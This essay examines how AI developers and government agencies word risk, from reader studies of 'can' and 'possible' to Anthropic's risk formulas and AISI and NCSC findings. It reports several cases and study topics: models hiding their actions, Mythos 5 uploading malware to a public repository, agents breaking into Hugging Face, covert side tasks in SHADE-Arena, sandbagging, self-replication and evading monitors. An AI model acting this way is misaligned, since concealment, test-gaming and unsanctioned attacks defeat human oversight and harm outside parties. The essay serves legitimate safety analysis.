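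People use "can" for the best result in a sample, which is rare by nature. But in a further experiment, readers took "can" statements to describe probable outcomes. For example, a reader who is told that a battery can last 3.5 hours expects the next one to last about that long, when the speaker means that a battery once did.

The battery sentence closely resembles a capability finding, because both describe the best a product did in a test. AISI's April test supports the statement "Claude Mythos Preview can take over a small company network", since the model did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The battery experiments suggest that many readers would take this statement to mean that the model usually succeeds. The experiments do not address whether readers would also conclude that the model is likely to attack a company.

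*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments in which people estimated how often the effects of products such as drugs and cosmetics occur. They thought that the harmful side effects a product "can" have were more frequent than its intended benefits. This suggests that a warning with "can" leads people to estimate a high frequency of harm. The comparison with AI is imperfect because everyone who takes a drug risks its side effects, whereas a cyberattack by a model usually requires someone to ask for it or a model inclined to do it unasked.

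People use "possible" much like "can". In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), 50 people recruited online completed sentences about batteries, a diet and jeans that shrink in the wash. About three-quarters used "possible" for the highest value in the data and "certain" for the lowest. In the same paper, 43 Norwegian students judged what probability a speaker has in mind when saying that a battery will "possibly" last three hours, and their average answer was 53 per cent. Yet in experiments of this kind, the top value typically occurs in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

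### Numbers without words

If words like "possible" cause the trouble, replacing them with numbers might fix it. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota tested this with climate predictions. Participants saw a chart showing how many projections gave each rise in sea level for 2100. They then filled in the missing figure in a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea will rise ... inches". For some participants the sentence gave the probability only as a word, for some only as a range of percentages, and for others as both. Finally, all participants estimated the probability of the rise they had chosen.

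| Prediction | Format | Chose an extreme rise | Share of projections with the chosen rise (average) | Probability people gave it (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 10–33% | Word | 90% | 5% | 25% |
| | Number | 15% | 23% | 54% |
| | Both | 62% | 14% | 29% |
| "Possible" or 33–66% | Word | 47% | 25% | 58% |
| | Number | 18% | 32% | 54% |
| | Both | 3% | 37% | 55% |

Numbers helped people choose a suitable outcome. When the sentence they had to complete gave only "a probability between 10% and 33%", most chose a moderate rise, which on average occurred in 23 per cent of the projections. But they then put its probability at 54 per cent, far above the stated range. Across four experiments, neither numbers alone nor numbers with words consistently closed the gap between how often an outcome occurred and how probable people thought it was.

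Some of this gap may arise because readers take "will rise 14 inches" to mean "will rise at least 14 inches" and so give it a higher probability. That reading is reasonable, since a sea that has risen 16 inches has also risen 14. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) tested this explanation in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*. Only a minority of their participants read predictions that way, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the others.

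In the same paper, 114 British participants who could choose both the probability phrase and the outcome mostly predicted the most common outcome. They chose extreme outcomes in only 15 per cent of sentences. The preference for extremes in the earlier findings therefore comes from particular words, including "can" and "possible", rather than a general habit of prediction. But participants still overestimated the probability of the outcomes they chose, so naming any specific outcome may make it seem more probable than it is. If a developer illustrates a rare failure with one vivid case, some readers will probably overestimate how often it happens.

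### Severe outcomes and common ones

AI risk reports deal with severe outcomes, and severity affects the probability people read into a word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence. Weber and Hilton (1990), Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) and Harris and Corner (2011) all found that, among equally common events, people read a higher probability into the same phrase when the event is more severe. For example, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, though the two conditions were equally common.

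People may take a probability word to mean a higher probability when the news is bad because they know that speakers hedge more out of tact. A patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor is being kind. Readers could also assume a higher probability if they suspect a company of playing down the dangers of its own product.

An event's rarity has the opposite effect to its severity. Wallsten and colleagues found that people read lower probabilities into words about rare events, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be unprecedented. The severity experiments controlled for how common the events were, so they can't establish which effect would be stronger for an event that is both severe and unprecedented. Readers may therefore not always inflate "possible" when the subject is a disaster.

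### Unlikely to fail, likely to succeed

"Possible" and "not certain" convey almost the same probability. The Norwegian students put them at 53 and 48 per cent on average. But Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon explain that "possible" makes people think of reasons the event would happen, whereas "not certain" and "unlikely" make them think of reasons it wouldn't.

This difference can change decisions. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues cite, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help as when they read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had assigned both phrases the same probability. Readers will probably worry more if a developer writes that there is "some possibility" of sabotage than if it writes that sabotage is "quite uncertain". Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible"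 draws attention first to safety and then to danger.

The probabilities readers assign to opposite terms also do not add up to 100 per cent. In the Dutch survey, "likely" averaged 75 per cent and "unlikely" 16 per cent. To readers, a safeguard described as "likely" to work therefore has about a 25 per cent chance of failing, compared with about 16 per cent if it is described as "unlikely" to fail.

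Readers may also disagree more about negative terms than positive ones. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation of people's best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". In Kucharski's quiz, where each phrase stood alone, it was 11 and 10. The extra disagreement may come from having to apply a negative term to a whole sentence, although the two groups of readers also differed in other ways. Some people may also misread the words. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski removes answers very far from a phrase's average, partly because some participants may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely".

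Neither the Dutch survey nor Kucharski's quiz included the phrase "cannot rule out", which contains two negatives. Its effect on readers is therefore uncertain, even though developers use it for some of their most serious findings.

### Adding a confidence level

There is less evidence on whether readers confuse confidence with likelihood. Research on climate reports suggests that a confidence level beside a likelihood term may change the probability readers infer from that term. This gives some support to the American rule that analysts must state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences. But it doesn't establish that readers take "high confidence" to mean "high probability", or that separate sentences would stop them.

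People consider a statement more accurate when it begins with "it is certain" than with "I am certain", which sounds more like a personal opinion. Readers may therefore have found OpenAI's "meets" more convincing than its earlier "we now believe". But Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers are persuasive at first and lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while hedged statements build more lasting trust.

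### From batteries to system cards

None of these experiments used a system card. Their participants saw a bare phrase, a single sentence or a short scenario, while someone reading a card has to keep track of dozens of findings, some with conditions stated pages away. Most participants were students, online volunteers or paid survey-takers, and few were regulators or journalists.

The spread of meanings is the finding most likely to apply to system cards, because researchers have found it across several languages and subjects, among both experts and the public. Training seems unlikely to remove it. Wintle and colleagues report that even weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, vary as much as other people when the context changes.

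Printing numbers beside the probability words in a sentence should also help readers of system cards, though it is hard to predict how much. Compared with words alone, adding numbers raised the share of best estimates within the official range by 9 percentage points in one climate study and by 23 in the intelligence study.

The results on "can" are the most relevant to capability claims but also the hardest to transfer, because they come largely from one group of researchers and from simple quantities such as hours of battery life. A good capability finding also gives the number of attempts and successes, which the battery sentence does not. "The model can take over the network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts" may correct the impression that "can" creates, or readers may remember only the first half.

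Researchers could test this cheaply by showing one group AISI's short statement that Mythos Preview "can exploit systems with weak security posture" and another group the same statement with its conditions and success rate. Both groups would then estimate how often the model succeeds when told to attack, which would show whether readers mistake a best result for a typical one. They would also estimate how likely someone is to use the model against an ordinary company within a year, which would show whether readers mistake a capability for a likelihood.

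### Language models as readers

Many people now read a language model's summary of a report instead of the report, so how the model interprets probability words also matters. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models from six developers to assign a percentage to each of 11 probability expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

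The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, they tended to give higher figures than people. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for the models and 37 per cent for people. That gap may be due as much to the older studies as to the models, since the Norwegian students' average was 53. Earlier, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4 differed from a group of 123 people on 12 of 17 expressions, and that the medians for "likely" were 15 points apart.

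Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but four of the smaller models were off by more than 25. One of them, Mistral-7B, did no better than chance. Someone who uses a small model to summarise a report should therefore be especially wary of probability words it adds.

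A language model that assigns higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do does no harm by copying such a word from a report into its summary, but it can introduce errors when it converts words into numbers or numbers into words. If a developer writes that sabotage is "possible" and the summary puts the chance at 50 per cent, the developer never gave that figure. If the report gives a percentage and the summary replaces it with a word, people will tend to read the word as a lower probability than the report gave.

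Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it did not remove the upward shift. For "possible", it increased the variation in answers from several advanced models, including GPT-5.4. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, sometimes estimated how likely the text of the question was to occur in ordinary writing instead of answering the question.

These tests used single words, not risk reports, and did not include GPT-6 Astra or its successors. In a real report, a model's existing beliefs may matter more than the probabilities it usually assigns to words. Petridis and colleagues describe research by Belem and colleagues in which models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they believed the statement containing it, and did so much more than people did. A model's summary of a finding about AI risk could therefore partly reflect what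 the model already believed about that risk.

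## How laboratories combine capability and propensity into a risk rating

A developer that has studied a model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards still has to judge how dangerous the model is overall. Anthropic gives its judgement as a short phrase. These are its main ratings of the risk that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe:

| Date | Main models | Rating | Pathways considered |
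|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | 9 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | 8 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | 6 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low | 8 |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low | 8 |

A pathway is a concrete route to harm, such as a model planting a back door in code for later models to use, or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

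Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, whereas Mythos Preview could do much of the work that would take a specialist hours or days, yet the risk rating hardly changed. Better behaviour and stronger safeguards may have offset the growth in ability, or "very low" may be broad enough to cover a large increase in risk. Anthropic does not give a numerical range for "very low", so readers have to examine the arguments behind the rating.

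### The first two ratings

The trial report by Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic, 2025) made three claims about Claude Opus 4, of which only the third is about propensity. First, the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. Second, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when testers told it to. Third, it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

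Part of the evidence for the second claim came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without getting caught. With extended reasoning on, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic said it was not highly confident in its elicitation, so a determined tester might have got the model to perform better.

Limited ability protects against some harms better than others. A model that makes errors within an hour cannot carry out a plan that needs weeks of flawless, hidden work, but it could still leak a company secret in a single message. Anthropic considered deliberate leaks the pathway it was least able to rule out and the one furthest from causing a catastrophe. It was "reasonably confident" in its overall rating but gave no probability, because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on a precise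 one.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gives this model the same rating, on the basis of four claims:

1. Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
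3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without revealing its reasoning and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find it very difficult to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards.

Anthropic now relied more on evidence about propensity, which the first two claims concern. But the second claim depends on the third, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model can fake one. The evidence of good propensity therefore depends on a claim of limited capability, which will be harder to defend as models get stronger. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had a weaker case for ruling out dangerous goals that a model adopts only in narrow circumstances.

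The rating concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, not the probability of the catastrophe itself. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise that probability by half or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 2 per cent to 3 per cent. If the chance of such sabotage is 1 per cent, it adds only 0.01 percentage points to the expected risk.

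In its company-wide report of the same month, Anthropic says it assesses two quantities for each danger. One is marginal risk, the risk its models add to that from other developers' models. The other is absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company's marginal risk can be small just because its competitors are equally dangerous. The summary table nevertheless gives only one rating per danger. Below the table, Anthropic writes that risks are "low" for all four dangers, although it had just rated three of them "very low". It was presumably using "low" in the everyday sense, but in August "low" became the name of a rating above "very low".

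### METR's agreement

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March 2026 and agreed with its conclusion, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed partly because the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for weeks without incident, which was not part of Anthropic's argument.

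Weeks of public use are good evidence that a model does not often do visible harm, but much weaker evidence against slow or hidden sabotage. Anthropic describes a possible model that would act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely in models at or below the level of Opus 4.6.

Evidence from public use also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. It can help justify releasing the next model, but only if the two are similar. Anthropic accepts this limit when it argues from earlier models, since it requires that the previous model was trained in a similar way and was not dramatically less capable.

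### Mythos Preview: better aligned and riskier

That argument was weaker for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models. Anthropic's experiments in deliberately training misaligned models had also used much weaker models, so the results were limited evidence about Mythos Preview.

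Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released. But it was much more capable, especially at software engineering and hacking, which made it better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic's staff also let it work more independently. It sometimes took "concerning actions" to get past obstacles in difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively hidden what they did.

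Anthropic had improved its monitoring and alignment tests since Opus 4.6, but it also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at the model's current ability, but warned that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models. It concluded that the risk was very low but higher than before.

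To reach this conclusion, Anthropic assessed separately whether the model would attempt harm and whether an attempt would succeed. In symbols:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The first factor mostly reflects propensity, and Anthropic estimates it from alignment tests, training data and early use inside the company. The second factor depends on the model's capability and the safeguards it would have to defeat.

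By this equation, a better-behaved model can be more dangerous. Suppose an older model does a million tasks a year, attempts sabotage in one task out of 100,000, and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts. It makes ten attempts a year, with 0.1 expected successes. A newer model attempts sabotage half as often per task, but its developer trusts it with five million tasks a year, and it succeeds in 4 per cent of its attempts. It makes 25 attempts a year, with one expected success. The newer model has half the propensity but causes ten times the expected harm.

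Errors in the two factors can be linked. Anthropic uses tests of covert capability, the ability to act undetected, in assessing both factors. A model that is good at hiding could conceal bad tendencies from the alignment tests and get past the monitors. If the covert-capability tests underestimate the model, and each factor is therefore estimated at a third of its true value, the product will be a ninth of its true value.

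A model's own judgement can also link capability and propensity. thezvi points out that a model that can predict a plan will fail has a reason not to try it. Its attempts might therefore begin suddenly, well after it has gained the necessary skills. If so, a developer can't assume that a model that has never attempted sabotage will still refrain once sabotage would work.

The comparison with "previous models" is also inexact, because Anthropic had changed what it was rating. In February the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes". It also dropped two pathways that involved outside organisations, because Mythos Preview was not on general release. These changes would tend to lower the rating, but the April report covers "significantly harmful" outcomes where the February report covered "catastrophic" ones, which would tend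 to raise it.

### A one-word correction

In June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners. General release opened new pathways to harm, and the model scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview in alignment tests, but Anthropic still rated the alignment risk "very low".

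When Anthropic published the system card on 9 June, the risk rating was "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. Before then, readers could not have worked out from the evidence which rating was right, because neither term specifies how much risk it allows.

Anthropic rated its next models by comparing them with earlier ones. On 30 June it judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In July it argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and had no new concerning alignment properties. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the resulting rating as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". By then, "very low" covered at least two levels of risk that Anthropic could rank but had not measured.

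Rating a model by comparison is reasonable, since a new model that is neither more capable of harm nor more inclined to it should be no riskier than the old one. But any error in the old model's rating carries over to the new one. Anthropic used Fable 5's "very low" rating to support its rating for Opus 5, then raised its overall rating to "low" three weeks later.

### "Low" in August

The August change came after incidents in cybersecurity exercises, including one in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a real public repository. Anthropic said in September that the new rating reflected "increased uncertainty" following the disclosure of these incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" out of caution.

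An intelligence analyst might have reported this as an unchanged likelihood with lower confidence. Anthropic did something similar in February, when it described the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The August phrase for misalignment does not separate likelihood from confidence, so a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell whether the models looked more dangerous or Anthropic trusted its arguments less.

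Still, doubt about an argument can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 0.1 per cent if Anthropic's reasoning is sound and 10 per cent if it isn't. With a 5 per cent chance that the reasoning is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.6 per cent. If an incident raises that chance to 20 per cent, the overall risk rises to about 2.1 per cent, even though neither risk estimate has changed. Anthropic was therefore probably right to raise the rating, but a separate statement of confidence would have made the reason clear.

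The same report corrects an earlier risk rating because of a gap in safeguards, not because of a model's capability or propensity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February rating was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because the company did not know about the gap.

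The rating for automated research also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" by August. METR judged the February rating to be inadequately supported. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of the automated research section and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports "noticeably less conviction" behind the August rating, because Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

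### The August formula

The August report also contains Anthropic's most formal account of misalignment risk. It defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations in the company's models with safeguards in place. Misalignment here is a property of a model's internal processing, so it may not show in the model's behaviour.

Anthropic first sets aside *engineered* misalignment, which someone causes deliberately, for instance by planting bad training data. It then sets aside harm outside its eight pathways. It argues that both are low, and divides what remains into three kinds of misalignment:

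- *Known* misalignment is a form and degree of misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think probably exists.
- *Unknown, severe and pervasive* misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
- *Unknown, severe and context-dependent* misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

"Severe" means that the misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways. The total for these pathways is a sum:

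R = R(known) + R(pervasive) + R(context-dependent)

Each term is a product of three factors:

R = P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent. The April equation covered whether a model would attempt harm and whether it would succeed. The August equation also covers how bad the harm would be and whether it comes from a fault Anthropic has already seen.

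Anthropic fills in the factors with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if present (H) | Would safeguards prevent the harm? (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for P and H combined, with less confidence | Included in P | Likely |

The three terms cover every misalignment exactly once, because a misalignment is either known or unknown, and an unknown one is either pervasive or context-dependent. The product is also correct as long as U is a fraction of the harm rather than of the incidents. If safeguards stop 99 incidents that would each do one unit of harm but miss one that does 1,000 units, they stop 99 per cent of the incidents, but about 91 per cent of the harm remains.

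thezvi calls the decomposition an "accounting identity", which is true but of doubtful use when nobody can measure the quantities in it. Because the equation holds by definition, it would hold even for a model that was certain to cause a disaster, so it cannot establish that a risk is low. All the evidence about risk has to come from the values of P, H and U.

### Why words do not multiply

Suppose a harm requires two events, and an analyst judges the first "unlikely" and the second "unlikely" once the first has happened. On the American intelligence scale, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, so the chance of both is between 0.20 × 0.20 and 0.45 × 0.45, or about 4 to 20 per cent. Most of this range is "very unlikely" on the same scale, and the bottom of it is "almost no chance". The combined outcome therefore needs a lower term than "unlikely", but the analyst's words alone do not determine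 which one.

The same problem affects reassuring words. If two safeguards must both work and each is "likely" to (55 to 80 per cent), the chance that both do is about 30 to 64 per cent, which could be "unlikely", "roughly even" or "likely".

Small risks from separate pathways can add up to a worrying total. If each of eight independent pathways has "almost no chance" of leading to harm, meaning 1 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one does is about 8 to 34 per cent.

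In Anthropic's formula, the term for pervasive misalignment combines a "very unlikely" probability with safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. If both phrases had their meanings on the American scale, with "somewhat likely" read generously as "likely", the probability would be 5 to 20 per cent, and 20 to 45 per cent of the harm would get past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives 1 to 9 per cent, before accounting for the size of the harm. Anthropic does not use the American scale and almost certainly has smaller numbers in mind, but readers cannot find out what they are.

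The ends of these ranges are less probable than the middle if errors in the separate judgements are unrelated. But if several judgements rest on the same mistaken assumption, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic's formula has this weakness because many of its inputs depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Agreeing on the phrase "very low" does not resolve a disagreement about the probability. Kent's colleagues had all approved "serious possibility" while their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. The usual defence of using words instead of numbers is that numbers would be guesses, and the pilot's authors could not agree on one.

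### thezvi's objections

thezvi would be inclined to rate the August risk "medium". He notes that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey". This applies to his own rating too. He and Anthropic may disagree about the danger, or they may mostly disagree about what to call it.

He also argues that Anthropic's overall rating could never have been "very low", because Anthropic rates engineered misalignment alone as "low", and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is right if "low" means the same thing in both places, and numerical ratings would have made the error easy to see.

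He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context could be that the model is confident it is not in a test, or that it has a great deal to gain. Anthropic's best reply is that an agent usually has to take many steps to cause a catastrophe, so a model that turns dangerous only in rare conditions would get few chances to complete them. This reply works only if those conditions are unrelated to the opportunity for harm, so it fails in thezvi's example, where the model misbehaves precisely when it has the most to gain.

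Anthropic and thezvi also disagree about whether safeguards would contain pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers this "somewhat likely". thezvi thinks it is unlikely, because if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it. But some safeguards don't depend on detection. For example, a model with no access to a system can't sabotage it, even if nobody suspects the model. This supports Anthropic's modest estimate, though less so for a model that is good at getting around restrictions.

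thezvi's strongest objection is to the list of eight pathways. Anthropic treats the list as close to complete, so it takes showing that each pathway is safe as showing that the whole is safe. thezvi replies that a developer has already prepared for the dangers on its own list, so they are a poor sample of the dangers it has not foreseen. The August rating supports him, because the incidents that led Anthropic to raise it were attacks on outside companies during security exercises. These do not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways, and Anthropic has no separate rating for cyber risk.

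The best argument for the formula is that it makes such objections possible. If Anthropic had published only the word "low", thezvi could have said little more than that he disagreed. Because it published separate claims, he could accept that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and reject the claim that the pathways are sufficient. He welcomed the report for its disclosures, but he had expected stronger arguments, and the ones it gave left him slightly less confident that the risk was low.

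### Google and OpenAI

Google's assessment of its Gemini 4 Argon model uses the standard risk-management distinction between *inherent* risk, which exists before safeguards, and *residual* risk, which remains after them. In Anthropic's notation, inherent risk corresponds to P × H and residual risk to P × H × U.

Distinguishing inherent from residual risk is useful because two models can have the same residual risk for different reasons. One may be too weak to do much harm, while the other is dangerous but has strong filters. If thieves steal both models, the second becomes far more dangerous than the first. The gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards, for example, raised the residual risk without changing the inherent risk. But inherent risk combines capability with propensity, so readers can't tell from a high inherent risk rating whether the model needs better training or its users need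 closer checks.

OpenAI's High and Critical tiers rate capability alone, so a model's behaviour does not affect its tier. Under such a system, Mythos Preview's better alignment would not have changed its rating, and its greater skill at hacking could only have raised it. Because the tiers measure only capability, they are easier to test than an overall risk rating, although OpenAI also had to use judgement when it moved Astra from "cannot rule out" to Critical.

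A tier also leaves out the likelihood of harm. OpenAI has a separate standard for release, that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but like Anthropic's "very low", it has no numerical range. Readers therefore can't tell from it exactly how much risk OpenAI accepted when it released Astra.

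## How government and international reports phrase AI risk

Anthropic and OpenAI rate risk in words without attaching numbers to them. Some governments have for years used likelihood terms defined by numbers, and their agencies now write about AI. Readers of these official documents need to know whether a sentence is about what a model can do, what it tends to do, what human attackers want, or how probable an event is, and whether the writer has defined the words.

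### Three judgements about cyber attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its assessment of AI and cyber threats to 2027 in May 2025. NCSC draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic material. It prints the British probability yardstick near the start and states that it uses the scale for every assessment, judgement and prediction. Three of its judgements contain these parts:

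| Event | Actor | Probability term | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks | Not named | Unlikely (about 25–35%) | "To 2027" |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag or stay the same | Advanced threat actors | Realistic possibility (about 40% to below 50%) | By 2027 |
| Use of AI-enabled automation to evade detection and attack on a larger scale | Skilled cyber actors | Highly likely (about 80–90%) | By 2027 |

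The judgement on fully automated attacks has no clear end date, because "to 2027" could mean until the year begins or until it ends, about 20 or 32 months after publication. NCSC also doesn't define "development" or "advanced". In AISI's December 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network without human help. If "development" means that somebody has built a system able to do this, the event has arguably happened. If it means that attackers use such a system against real targets, a simulation can't show whether it has happened. Even if it has, that wouldn't prove NCSC wrong, since about three in ten of the events that its analysts call "unlikely" should happen.

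The next sentence is harder to defend because it presents a chance of about 70 per cent as a certainty. NCSC writes, with no probability term, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

The judgement on critical systems applies only if defences lag or stay the same, so a reader who wants the overall probability also needs to know how likely that is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a lag is 80 per cent, and that critical systems become more vulnerable in 45 per cent of cases with a lag and 10 per cent without one. The overall probability is 38 per cent, which falls in the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility". This is the probability that systems become more vulnerable, not that someone attacks them.

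The forecast that skilled attackers will use AI-enabled automation depends on both their ability and their intent, which NCSC doesn't estimate separately. Treating them together is reasonable for criminals, who usually adopt useful tools, but would require a larger assumption about a government that might hold back for political reasons.

In NCSC's assessment, the intent to attack always comes from humans. NCSC does not discuss a model that attacks an outside target on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The assessment therefore provides no evidence about any model's propensity, including whether AI agents will overstep their instructions.

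The NCSC expresses the most certainty about its least specific predictions. Five of its six key judgements include the phrase "almost certainly". One of those five is that AI will make "elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient", which would be true if a single step became slightly faster. The forecast about fully automated attacks is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong.

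The document gives no confidence ratings, although British standards provide for them. The closest it comes is the sentence "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of about 55 to 75 per cent. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust the other judgements somewhat, but they can't tell which ones a surprise would upset. NCSC also departs from the yardstick when it writes that "there is a risk" that developers will put early release before security.

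By June 2026 officials were using stronger language. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. In Axios' summary, the warning has a time frame but no probability, and "dramatically" is too vague to define the event, so nobody could later score it as a forecast. It may still move a company to act sooner than NCSC's careful wording would.

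### Success rates from the AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the same government as NCSC but reports its results differently. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the latest from October 2025, and warns that it "should not be read as a forecast". It typically reports success rates. For example, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50 per cent of the time on average, compared with just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

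Readers can still mistake such a rate for a likelihood. The summary reports that success rates on self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The higher figure measures how the two best models scored on 11 simplified tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks, and not how likely a model is to copy itself across the internet.

On whether models could escape, AISI writes that they are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". This is one of the few places where AISI estimates how likely an event is, and it gives no range for "unlikely". A civil servant who had just read NCSC's assessment might take it to mean 25 to 35 per cent, an alarming chance of success for a model trying to escape. The word "succeed" also presupposes an attempt, so the estimate doesn't cover how often models would try.

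AISI defines self-replication as models creating copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". This definition describes a propensity, but AISI tests self-replication as a capability, by setting tasks and counting successes. It separates the two more carefully for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. Under one heading it reports that some models can sandbag "when prompted to do so", and under another that it has yet to detect any model doing so intentionally during its test runs. For the second finding, AISI used an automated search of more than 2,700 records of past tests to look for reasoning about underperforming. The phrase "yet to detect" is accurate because, as AISI acknowledges, models may sandbag in ways this search would miss.

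Some of AISI's most useful figures describe people using a model. Non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high, because odds rise faster than probabilities. For example, if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 54 per cent of the model group would have, or 2.7 times as many. This kind of result is closer to real harm than a model's test score, but it doesn't measure how many people would want to misuse such a protocol.

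Readers can also easily mistake a measured gap between models for a forecast. In 2026 UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. That figure comes from comparing its scores with those of earlier closed models, so it does not establish that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within 7 months.

### American evaluations

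The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for the federal government. In July 2026, it and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts. The agencies conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own "when directed to do so and given initial network access".

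This is a finding about the model's capability. The agencies state the main conditions in the same sentence as the claim, and explain in the next sentence that the range has no active defenders and contains an intentional attack path. They report separately that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

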